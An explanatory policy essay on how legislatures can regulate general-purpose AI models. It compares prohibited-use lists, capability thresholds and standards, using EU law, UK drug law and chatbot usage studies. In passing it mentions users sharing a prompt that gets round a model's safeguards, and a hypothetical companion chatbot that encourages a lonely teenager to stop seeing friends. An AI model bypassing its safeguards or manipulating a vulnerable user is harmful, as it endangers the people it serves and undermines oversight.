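# Regulating general-purpose AI models when their uses cannot be listed in advance

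## What is a general-purpose model, and who handles it between training and use?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are the best-known examples. The same model can draft a school essay, summarise a contract, correct computer code and hold a conversation about a divorce. This range makes it awkward to regulate, because nobody can list everything people will do with the model when a developer releases it. Yet a legislature writing a rule has to name in advance a use, a capability, a kind of harm, a setting or a type of service. The European Union, several US states and the United Kingdom all face this difficulty, and they have chosen different things to name.

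### A model without a task

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose model to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act's definition, published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a model that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated by other companies into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer brings the model to market, whether as a download or as a paid online service, but excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It mentions training on large amounts of data by "self-supervision" as a typical feature, not a requirement. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left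 this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

Older machine-learning models were each built for one task. To build software that finds brain tumours, engineers collected scans, doctors marked the tumours, and the engineers trained a model to reproduce the marks. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that every new task needed a new set of marked examples and a new model, and that a model could be tied very closely to its task. One tumour detector did well on scans from one medical centre but significantly worse on similar scans from another. The way to test such a model is obvious, because its builders know what it should predict. They can hold back some examples from training and compare the model's answers with the right ones.

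Self-supervision removes the need for marking. The developer hides words in ordinary text, often just the next word, and trains the model to supply them. To do this well for any text, the model has to form some internal representation of how language works, which it can also use for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give this account of the difference in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They add that a company can fine-tune the finished model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of examples, without knowing how the developer built it. The developer need not know how anyone will fine-tune the model, or for what purpose.

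The line between general-purpose models and other models is partly a matter of convention. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The test can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Commission allows for exceptions. A model that can do little besides transcription, weather forecasting or playing games is not general-purpose, even if it exceeds the computation threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The same overview notes that the Commission preferred to define these models by a single figure for computation rather than a list of tasks or capabilities.

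A model is a file of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most people can do little with it without software that lets them type in questions. The Act calls the model combined with such software an AI system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives GPT as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. OpenAI supplies both, whereas Microsoft supplies Copilot, a system that runs on OpenAI's model. The Act calls ChatGPT and Copilot general-purpose AI systems because they can serve many different purposes. A CV screener that runs on the same model is also an AI system, but it has a specific purpose.

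### From the developer to the user

Suppose that a developer trains one model that handles both text and images, and four companies build products on it. An education company sells schools a tutor that explains fractions and marks homework. A recruitment-software firm sells employers a screener that ranks CVs. A photo app uses the model to edit pictures on request, and a start-up offers a companion, a chatbot with a name and a personality that remembers past conversations. The products share a model, but the ways they might fail have very little else in common. The tutor may teach a wrong method, and the screener may mark women down. The photo editor may put a real woman's face on a naked body, and the companion may encourage a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends. Actual uses are also varied. Wang and colleagues list hiring, lending, housing, children's stories, legal drafting and computer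 code among the uses of general-purpose AI, and each raises its own concerns.

The developer is the first to handle the model. EU law calls it a "provider", which means whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The developer knows the model's architecture, its training data, the amount of computation used to train it and the results of its own tests. It controls the training, including the safeguards that lead the model to refuse certain requests, and sets the terms for others' access. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also watch for abuse and close accounts, but it gives up that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

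The developer does not know the setting in which its model will be used. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the developer can foresee generic risks, such as disinformation or help with writing malware. But Wang and colleagues think many of the final uses are hard or even impossible to foresee. They compare the developer's legal position with that of telephone makers, who are not legally liable for crimes that people organise by phone. They do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since a handful of companies control the models on which everyone else depends.

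A cloud company often comes next. Microsoft and Amazon host models from many developers, and the recruitment-software firm may well rent access from one of them. Schnurr observes that the firm then has a contract with the host but not with the developer. The firm may also fine-tune the model on its customers' past hiring decisions. Under EU law, this would rarely make it a provider of the model, because the European Commission sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training computation, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

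The integrator, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", turns the model into a product. In the example, the integrators are the education company, the recruitment-software firm, the photo app and the start-up. Each of them decides what its product is for, writes the instructions that the model receives with every request, adds data, and designs what appears on the screen, such as whether a recruiter sees only a score or a score with reasons. An integrator knows its market, but it knows mainly what the developer passes on about the model. The Act requires most developers to give integrators the acceptable use policy, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the model's intended tasks and the type and origin of its training data.

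The integrator still cannot see many of the model's capabilities. A model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them, yet, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they are "not visible from any single application". The education company will test the model on fractions but has little reason to find out whether it can also explain how to culture a pathogen.

Some parties may not know that they are contributing to a product. AI agents are systems that call on outside tools, such as search engines, while they run. A search company may not know that its results feed what the Act calls a high-risk system, which has a sensitive use such as hiring or exam scoring and carries heavier duties. Schnurr notes that the connection forms only at the moment of use, which makes a written agreement between the two companies hard to imagine.

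The deployer is the school or the employer. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority". The deployer knows the pupils or applicants and how the result could affect them. It controls which staff use the tool, what they enter into it, and whether a person looks at the ranking before rejection letters go out. It usually knows the least about the model itself. The user is the person who types the request, either a pupil or a recruiter on the employer's staff. The applicant whose CV the screener ranks is neither deployer nor user, and may never learn that a model was involved.

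The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so there is no deployer when a private person uses the photo editor or the companion. The chain then runs directly from the integrator to the user, and only the user knows what the request is for.

A general-purpose model can be put to a new use without an integrator building a tool for it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, but someone in a company starts screening CVs with it anyway. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, possibly without noticing.

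### What the model is for

Manufacturers cannot track how their products are used after sale, so product law requires them to state what each product is for. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that the AI Act borrowed this idea, called "intended purpose", from EU product safety law. An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

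Its companion concept is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. For example, a ladder manufacturer knows that people stand on the top step, even though it does not intend them to, so it must account for this in the ladder's design and warnings.

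Many of the Act's rules depend on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Testing has to measure a system against its intended purpose, because the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. The purpose also helps determine whether a system is high-risk, defines proper use for the deployer, and determines when someone who puts the system to a new use becomes responsible for it. Because the Act also considers foreseeable misuse, a provider cannot avoid responsibility by describing its product very narrowly.

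On the day of its release, the model in the example had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, because the Act defines intended purpose and foreseeable misuse for systems and not for models. The nearest substitute is the list of intended tasks in the developer's documentation, which for this model might be answering questions, analysing documents, and creating and editing images. The tutor, the screener, the editor and the companion all fit that description, as would many other products. The acceptable use policy narrows the range somewhat, but it lists what customers may not do, not what the model is for. A use can be a misuse only by comparison with some purpose, so a purpose this broad leaves misuse almost undefined as well. If the developer intends "editing images", it is hard to say which edit departs from that intention. The purpose becomes specific when the recruitment-software firm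 prints a brochure that offers to rank applicants for office jobs.

Gstrein and colleagues remark that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any one of the Act's risk categories because by definition it has no specific purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, holds that the user defines the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot, because the user determines what to do with it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instead base the purpose on how the provider presents the system. If the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses across all its materials, the Commission will deem its purpose to include them. A system could therefore have a high-risk purpose before anyone uses it.

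### Four things a legislature can name

A prohibited-use list is a closed set of practices that the law forbids outright, so the legislature must name each one. The AI Act's list has nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A capability threshold triggers extra obligations once a model reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of what people use it for. To set one, the legislature must name the capability or a measurable proxy for it, such as the amount of computation used in training.

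A duty of care requires a developer or another party to take reasonable steps against harm. The legislature does not have to list those steps or every harm, but it must name who owes the duty and usually a kind of harm or type of service. A deployment-context obligation depends on the setting in which someone uses AI, so the legislature must name the setting, as the Act's high-risk rules do with CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring.

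The EU, the US states and the UK are useful to compare because largely the same models are sold in all of them under different laws. The EU has put several of these instruments into one statute, which, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The US states legislate separately and have chosen different targets. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 targets the developers of the largest models, while Colorado's 2024 law set requirements for high-risk systems across many domains. The UK has followed what Teichmann calls a "pro-innovation, context-driven approach", which starts from the setting where people use AI rather than from the model.

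## What does a list of prohibited uses take for granted?

A list of prohibited uses can fail if any one of four assumptions is false. The first is that the legislature can name harmful uses before they occur. The second is that it can word each ban to cover the harmful use without also covering harmless ones that resemble it. The third is that whoever must obey the ban can tell which use is taking place. The fourth is that the legislature can add a use it missed before the omission does much harm.

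### Naming, wording, knowing and amending

A legislature that drew up its list before anyone sold companion chatbots would probably not have thought to ban one that encourages a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends. Foreseeing the use is the only difficulty here, since the behaviour is easy to describe, the start-up selling the chatbot has the conversations on its servers, and a determined legislature could pass a ban in weeks. But the first teenagers to use the product would have had no protection, because nobody named the use in time. AI tools that undress people in photographs are a real example, since the EU's original list of prohibited uses did not mention them.

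A cautious legislature might choose broader words, such as "emotional manipulation by software". These would cover the companion, but perhaps also a charity appeal and a well-made video game. Wording can go wrong even when the legislature foresaw the use. The EU's list bans emotion recognition at work, which an employer is unlikely to adopt unknowingly. Software that watches a lorry driver's face for exhaustion works in much the same way, and may save the driver's life. The preamble to the AI Act therefore states that pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, but it does not mention boredom, which a factory owner might also want to detect.

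The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture". His example from 1958, reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page, is a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He wrote that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of cases where it is unclear whether the word applies.

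Hart later traced the penumbra to two human limits in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers do not know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, so they have not decided what they want to happen in the cases they have not pictured. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had never weighed the quiet against a child's fun until a child turned up with an electric toy car. Reading the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle the matter, so somebody has to choose.

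The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied to Hart that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's example was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet the rule hardly seems meant to keep it out. Hart thought rules were still worth having despite doubtful cases. He was arguing partly against the legal realists, who, as Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* explains, concluded from such cases that laws cannot be rules at all. A ban on vehicles still keeps out nearly all the traffic. A list of banned AI uses can likewise exclude the plain cases, but doubtful ones will arise more often than in a park because people try new things with a general-purpose model every day.

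Fraud shows that a list of prohibited uses can fail solely because the developer cannot tell what a request is for. Legislatures named fraud as a crime centuries ago and courts know what it means, so the law needs no amendment. But a bank's customer service department and a fraudster may both send a chatbot the same request for a polite message telling customers to update their account details. Whether the use is criminal depends on who sends the message, and to whom, after the conversation is over. If the model is open-weight, the developer does not even receive the request. A ban can still bind the fraudster, who knows what the message is for, but the developer cannot comply by refusing fraudulent requests and granting honest ones.

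Amendment matters most when the legislature has overlooked a use, but slow amendment can also be the only reason a list fails. A legislature in 2015 might have considered software that imitates a particular person's voice and left it off the list because the results were too crude to deceive anyone. Once the imitations could fool a parent on the telephone, the use would have been easy to name, define and recognise, and the list's effectiveness would have depended on how quickly the legislature could add it. A two-year procedure is adequate for a harm that spreads over a decade but close to useless for one that spreads in a week.

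### Why legislatures write lists anyway

Lists have real advantages, most obviously legal certainty. The recruitment-software firm can read the EU's nine banned practices, and if its product is clearly not among them, it need not worry that a court will add a tenth in five years. This certainty also matters morally because it gives fair notice. It is unjust to fine a company or imprison a person for something they could not have known was forbidden, and the injustice grows with the penalty.

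A closed list also restrains officials, who can act only against the uses on it. Under a law against "harmful uses of AI", an official could pursue a satirist who makes unflattering videos of a minister and ignore a friendlier company whose product does more damage. Since most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless, a closed list protects many people.

A list also makes enforcement easier, because the authority has less to prove. In 2022 the EU was considering a proposal to add several misleading environmental claims to its blacklist of unfair commercial practices. The Norwegian Consumer Authority (2022) remarked that the changes largely codified existing case law, but welcomed them because blacklisting the practices would let authorities enforce the law more efficiently and make it clearer for traders. This is an enforcer's opinion and not a measurement, but it suggests that a list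 helps even an agency that could already act against such claims.

These advantages apply only to the uses on the list. A clear list of what is forbidden also shows what is allowed, and people who want to get round a ban read it at least as carefully as those who want to obey it.

### What a rule costs

Whether a list of prohibited uses is worth drawing up depends partly on how often the authorities will have to apply it. The economic argument for this comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, an American economist and legal scholar. Kaplow calls a law a rule if the legislature specifies what it requires before people act, and a standard if a court does so afterwards. A prohibited-use list is a set of rules, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and so is negligence, the general duty to take reasonable care.

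Somebody has to work out what a law requires, whether it is a rule or a standard. With a rule, the legislature does most of this work once, for everybody. With a standard, each driver has to guess what a court would think reasonable, and each court has to think it through again. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard, but less to apply.

Suppose a rule costs $1,000 to write and $1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100 to write and $10 to apply in each case. For *n* cases, the rule costs 1,000 + *n* dollars and the standard costs 100 + 10*n* dollars. The two cost the same at 100 cases, and the rule is cheaper beyond that.

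| Number of like cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 |

A single rule can settle many cases only if they are alike. The uses of a general-purpose model that nobody has named are mostly rare and varied. If 100 such uses each led to ten cases, the legislature would need 100 rules at a cost of 1,010 each, or 101,000 in total, whereas one standard would cover all 1,000 cases for 10,100. This comparison assumes that the legislature correctly predicts all 100 uses.

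But when very many people use the same model, a rare use can become common within days. Somebody posts a prompt that gets round a safeguard, and thousands of people copy it. If one of the 100 uses grows from ten cases to 10,000, courts would spend 100,000 judging them individually under the standard, while a new rule would deal with them for 11,000. A standard can therefore be cheaper for a model at the beginning of the month and a rule cheaper by the end, so a legislature that has committed to only one of the two will sometimes have the wrong one.

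The arithmetic slightly exaggerates the contrast, because once a higher court has decided a question under a standard, lower courts follow the decision much as they would a rule. It also gives every case the same weight, regardless of severity. A use that could kill thousands of people may deserve a rule even if it has never occurred, because a court would judge it only after the harm was done.

People often object that rules catch too much or too little. Kaplow treats this as a matter of how simple or complex a law is, which he separates from when the law gets its content. A crude rule fits badly, but a rule with twenty well-chosen exceptions may fit as well as any standard. To write those exceptions, however, the legislature must know the cases in advance, and with a general-purpose model it often does not.

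### A blacklist and a general clause

EU consumer law combines a list with a standard. *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, has an annex of practices that EU Monitor describes as "prohibited in all circumstances". The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the example of an advertisement that directly urges children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. An authority that finds such an advertisement need not show that it influenced anyone.

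A practice that is not on the blacklist may still be illegal. The Directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices in general terms, if they cause the average consumer to make a purchasing decision that he or she would not otherwise have made. A general clause also forbids any practice that meets two conditions. The practice must fall short of "professional diligence", roughly the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of an honest trader, and it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to. Under these general rules, the authority has to argue each case on its facts.

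The general clause can apply to a trader's new trick even if the blacklist doesn't name it. This matters because the EU can change the blacklist only by revising the Directive itself, so the law can't depend on quick amendment. Authorities and courts first dealt with the environmental claims under the general provisions, and in 2024, once the pattern was familiar, the EU moved several onto the blacklist. This sequence roughly follows Kaplow's reasoning, which favors a standard for early and varied cases and a rule for common ones. In its answers to questions about the 2024 changes, the European Commission describes general consumer law as a "safety net" that fills gaps in the rules for particular sectors.

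Adding a general clause to a blacklist removes some of the certainty that makes lists attractive, because a trader can no longer assume that whatever is missing from the list is lawful. The clause is also limited to one relationship, between trader and consumer, and one kind of harm, a distorted economic decision. And it solves a somewhat easier problem than a legislature faces with AI, because a trader knows what it is telling its customers, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its users are doing. A general clause does not give the developer that knowledge.

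### Drugs by name and drugs by effect

British drug law went further and changed the kind of thing it named. The explanatory notes to the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2016) describe the older system, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which lists controlled drugs in three classes. Cocaine is in Class A, cannabis in Class B and khat in Class C. Anyone could read the list to see which molecules to avoid, and from about 2008 shops began to sell new substances that mimicked the listed drugs. Their chemical make-up was "deliberately designed to evade the controls", according to the UK government's *Psychoactive Substances Bill Fact sheet* (2015).

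Europe's early-warning system detected 41 new substances in 2010 and 81 in 2013, according to the Home Office's *New Psychoactive Substances in England*. The government kept adding to the list, and the 1971 Act came to control more than 500 new substances, according to a Home Office (2018) report on its own early-warning system. But each addition required evidence about a particular molecular structure and its harms. Deen, Claridge and colleagues call this process labour-intensive and time-consuming in *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*. In its *Government response to New Psychoactive Substances Review Expert Panel Report*, the UK government conceded that the process was "inherently reactive" and might even be driving the market's development.

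The 2016 Act therefore defined drugs by their effect. It covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", meaning one that affects mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament then had to list exceptions, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Producing, importing or supplying any other substance for its psychoactive effect became a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession became a crime only in prison.

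The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the new drugs, open sale largely ended, and use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. But sales moved partly to street dealers, and use in prisons continued or grew. New substances also kept appearing, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. The review suggests that chemists still had reason to avoid the 1971 list, both because it carries heavier penalties and because of other countries' laws. It also warns that a nationwide ban leaves nothing to compare the results with, and some shops had closed or changed their stock before the Act took effect.

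The definition took more work to apply than a list of names, as Kaplow's account would predict. A prosecutor who charges someone with supplying a listed drug only has to show that the substance is that drug. Under the 2016 Act, the substance must also be shown to be psychoactive, and a new compound needs laboratory testing first. The courts rejected defendants' challenges to the tests for synthetic cannabinoids, as well as arguments that nitrous oxide was not psychoactive or was an exempt medicine. Two of the rulings, both on nitrous oxide, came from the Court of Appeal and bind lower courts, so later prosecutors don't have to argue the same points again.

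The new wording had borderline cases too. "Poppers", or alkyl nitrites, are liquids that people inhale for a brief high and to relax their muscles during sex. While the bill was before Parliament, the government believed that it covered them. In March 2016 the responsible minister, Bradley (2016), accepted expert advice that it did not, because poppers affect the brain only indirectly. Then in 2018 the Court of Appeal decided, in a case about nitrous oxide, that indirect effects count, which apparently meant that the definition covered poppers after all. The government's expert advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), recommended an explicit exemption in *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) and knew of no prosecutions in the meantime.

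The law kept its list of named drugs alongside the definition, and ministers still extend the list. The UK government's *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025) concerns a family of synthetic opioids that the law describes by a shared chemical structure, so one entry covers many compounds. As the title suggests, the advisers had returned to that description repeatedly. A similar description of the stimulants called cathinones had also missed some compounds. Jones writes in *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD* that, before agreeing to widen it, the government asked academics and the chemical and pharmaceutical industries whether the additional substances had legitimate uses. They identified none, so the wider description was easy to word.

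Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was much harder to regulate, and is the closest example in this history to a general-purpose product. Dentists use it for pain relief, caterers to whip cream, manufacturers to package food, and hobbyists to launch model rockets. Young people inhale it from balloons. The 2016 Act made it a crime to supply the gas knowing that someone would use it for its psychoactive effect, or being reckless about whether they would. Yet 9.0% of people aged 16 to 24 reported using it in 2016–17, and the share stayed between 8.7% and 8.8% from 2017 to 2020, according to the ACMD's *Nitrous oxide* (2023). Courts in England and Wales convicted only 31 people under the whole Act in 2020 and 49 in 2021. Chris Philp, then the policing minister, said the gas was "still widely available" (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Government plans to make nitrous oxide a controlled substance*).

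In November 2023 the government went back to banning substances by name and put nitrous oxide in Class C of the 1971 Act, against the advice of the ACMD, which had concluded that the harms were insufficient to justify this. Use among people aged 16 to 24 then fell from 3.3% to 1.3% in the year to March 2025 (Office for National Statistics, *Drug misuse in England and Wales*, 2025). In a Lords debate, a Home Office minister credited the new law with the decline and reported 242 convictions for supply in a single year (Parallel Parliament, *Nitrous Oxide Debate*, 2026).

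The figures support him less than they seem to. Use had already dropped to 3.9% in the first survey after the pandemic, before the gas went on the list. In the same year to March 2025, use of new psychoactive substances in this age group fell from 1.7% to 0.6%, a slightly steeper decline, although the nitrous oxide ban did not apply to them. It is uncertain how much naming the gas reduced use, but it probably made enforcement easier, since possession for inhalation is now an offence and the police can act against users as well as sellers.

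Listing nitrous oxide as a controlled drug also did not distinguish dealers from pastry chefs. The UK government's *Control of nitrous oxide under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* (2023) explains that the law permits possession unless the person intends "wrongful inhalation", which means deliberately inhaling the gas for anything other than medical or dental reasons. Someone caught with a canister has to show a legitimate purpose, and a supplier has to take reasonable steps to verify that the buyer's use is legitimate. The listing therefore depends on a standard of care for sellers, who cannot see how the gas is used after the sale. In the Lords debate of April 2026, Lord Storey described dealers who still buy canisters by the dozen and fill balloons to sell to young people.

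## How well were the uses and harms of these models foreseen?

AI companies and regulators have measured what people do with chatbots, and researchers have been cataloguing the harms of AI since before ChatGPT existed. Both records help to test whether a legislature can name harmful uses before they occur.

### What people do with chatbots

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. To protect privacy, they did not read the messages themselves but used a language model to sort each into one of 24 categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context. They checked this method against human judgments on a public set of conversations.

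Three broad topics made up about 77% of use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health tips, accounted for 29%, while writing and seeking information accounted for 24% each. Images and other media made up just over 7%. Tutoring accounted for 10.2% of messages and computer programming for 4.2%. David Deming, one of the economists on the study, wrote in his newsletter forklightning that he had expected programming's share to be much larger.

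The mix of uses also changed quickly. In one year, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, mainly because existing users changed their habits. A legislature that had carefully studied these users in 2024 would have had an outdated picture of them by 2025.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, regularly publishes a study called the Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 types of output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Use also varied by hour, with people asking for recipes at six in the evening and for advice about sleep at five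 in the morning.

Anthropic had to change its method for this edition because, within a year, much of the use had moved from conversation to long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Use is also spreading across more tasks. The previous edition drew on 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. NeuronFeed reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of the traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% three months earlier. A legislature trying to list uses would therefore find most of them in the other 81% of the traffic.

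These studies are much better at showing the range of uses than at finding the harmful ones. Neither company's scheme has a category for misuse. Under OpenAI's, a fraudster's message to bank customers would presumably count as personal writing, and a faked nude as image creation. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who gave their age as under 18, where one would first look for harm. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because, as Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a handful of laboratories hold most of the data. Other researchers must rely either on analyses that often address the laboratories' own questions or on public datasets that skew towards casual use.

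### Company and comfort

Companionship is a good test of foresight because the makers of general-purpose chatbots mostly did not build them for it. In a 2025 post about people who used Claude for emotional support and connection, Anthropic said that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection". The study behind the post sampled 4,459,238 conversations, according to Anthropic's appendix. BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* reports that people turned to Claude for emotional support and personal advice in 2.9% of them, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

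OpenAI's figures are similarly low, and both sets of figures contradict a widely read 2025 article that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Its author collected posts from Reddit, Quora and other online sources. Chatterji and colleagues think this made the sample unrepresentative, which is plausible because people are more likely to post about being consoled by a chatbot than about using one to shorten an email.

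Surveys that count people instead of messages give a different impression. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026 (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among those users, 53% named schoolwork as a reason and 9% named company or having someone to talk to. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) reports that slightly more than a third of those aged 13 to 17 had tried some form of roleplay with a chatbot. Ofcom also surveyed 2,081 adults, of whom 64% had recently used a chatbot and about one in eight had talked to an AI character.

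In a representative survey of 2,028 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages from adult ChatGPT users | 1.9% on relationships and personal reflection, 0.4% on games and roleplay |
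| Anthropic, 2025 study | Claude conversations | 2.9% for emotional support and advice, under 0.5% for companionship and roleplay |
| Ofcom | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 | 9% for company or someone to talk to |
| AI Security Institute | People in the UK | A third ever for emotional or social purposes, 4% daily |

The questions differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but they can all be right. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each, and 33 of them each send six messages about something that is troubling them. Those 198 messages are only about 2% of the 10,000 sent, although a third of the people have used the chatbot in this way. The share of people is probably the better guide for a legislature, because the harm is done to people. Even the small shares represent many messages. ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million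 a week.

These figures do not show that anyone was harmed. A child can enjoy a story with an invented character without becoming attached to it, and a child who asks for advice may not think of that as company. But the figures do show how hard it is to separate one use from another. Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety organisation, imagines a pupil who finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot and then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The pupil is still using the same product, which nobody sold as a companion. The AI Security Institute found that people who used AI for emotional purposes mostly used general-purpose assistants. A law that named only "companion chatbots" would therefore not cover most of this use.

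### What developers and legislators expected

OpenAI's early publications are a fair record of what one developer expected. In 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, it predicted writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It also predicted fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 added fraudulent academic essays. These predictions were fairly good. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT study asked for changes to the user's own text, such as editing or translation, which is roughly what a writing assistant does.

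OpenAI foresaw the scale of use much less well. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and the product had more than a million registered users within five days. By July 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, or around 10% of the world's adults. This matters for foresight because a misuse that only one person in a million would think of would now occur to hundreds of users.

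The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. It required providers of systems that converse with people to make clear that the system is a machine, mainly out of concern that someone might mistake it for a human. Any problem facing Ofcom's teenagers is a different one. Someone who asks a chatbot to pretend to be a person already knows that it is not one, and would learn nothing from a notice saying so.

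### What the catalogues of harm contain

Researchers were more systematic than either developers or legislators. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a catalogue of 21 risks from language models, which they drew from existing research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. They sorted the risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
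- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious uses, including fraud and cyberattacks
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as excessive trust in a system that seems human
- effects on jobs, access and the environment

The catalogue appeared a year before ChatGPT, and most of it still seems sound. But it covered only language, so it left out what a model might do with a photograph.

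*Governing General Purpose AI*, a paper from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, mapped nine risks for policymakers while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It attributed three to unreliable models (discrimination, misinformation together with privacy violations, and accidents) and three to misuse (cybercrime, biological weapons, and political manipulation or surveillance). The other three were effects on society as a whole, such as the concentration of economic power and the disruption that follows when people adopt a technology faster than institutions can adapt. The examples of disruption end with "various mental health concerns", after the labour market, schools and public debate.

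For the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, published in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues extracted 777 risks from 43 existing classifications of AI risk. They coded each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They also grouped the risks by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains. On average, a classification covered only 34% of the subdomains, and the most complete covered about 70%, so each group of experts had missed many risks that others had already recorded. These specialists left gaps even though they had no need to agree on a legal text, and a parliament working from any one of their lists would have inherited them.

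Unlike these catalogues of possible harms, incident databases record harms that have occurred, or at least those that reached the news. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, launched in 2020. Members of the public submit reports, mostly press articles, and editors group the articles that describe the same event. Dramatic events in countries with an active press are therefore more likely to be recorded. A rejected job applicant who never learned that software had ranked her CV can't report anything, so the number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of how common each harm is.

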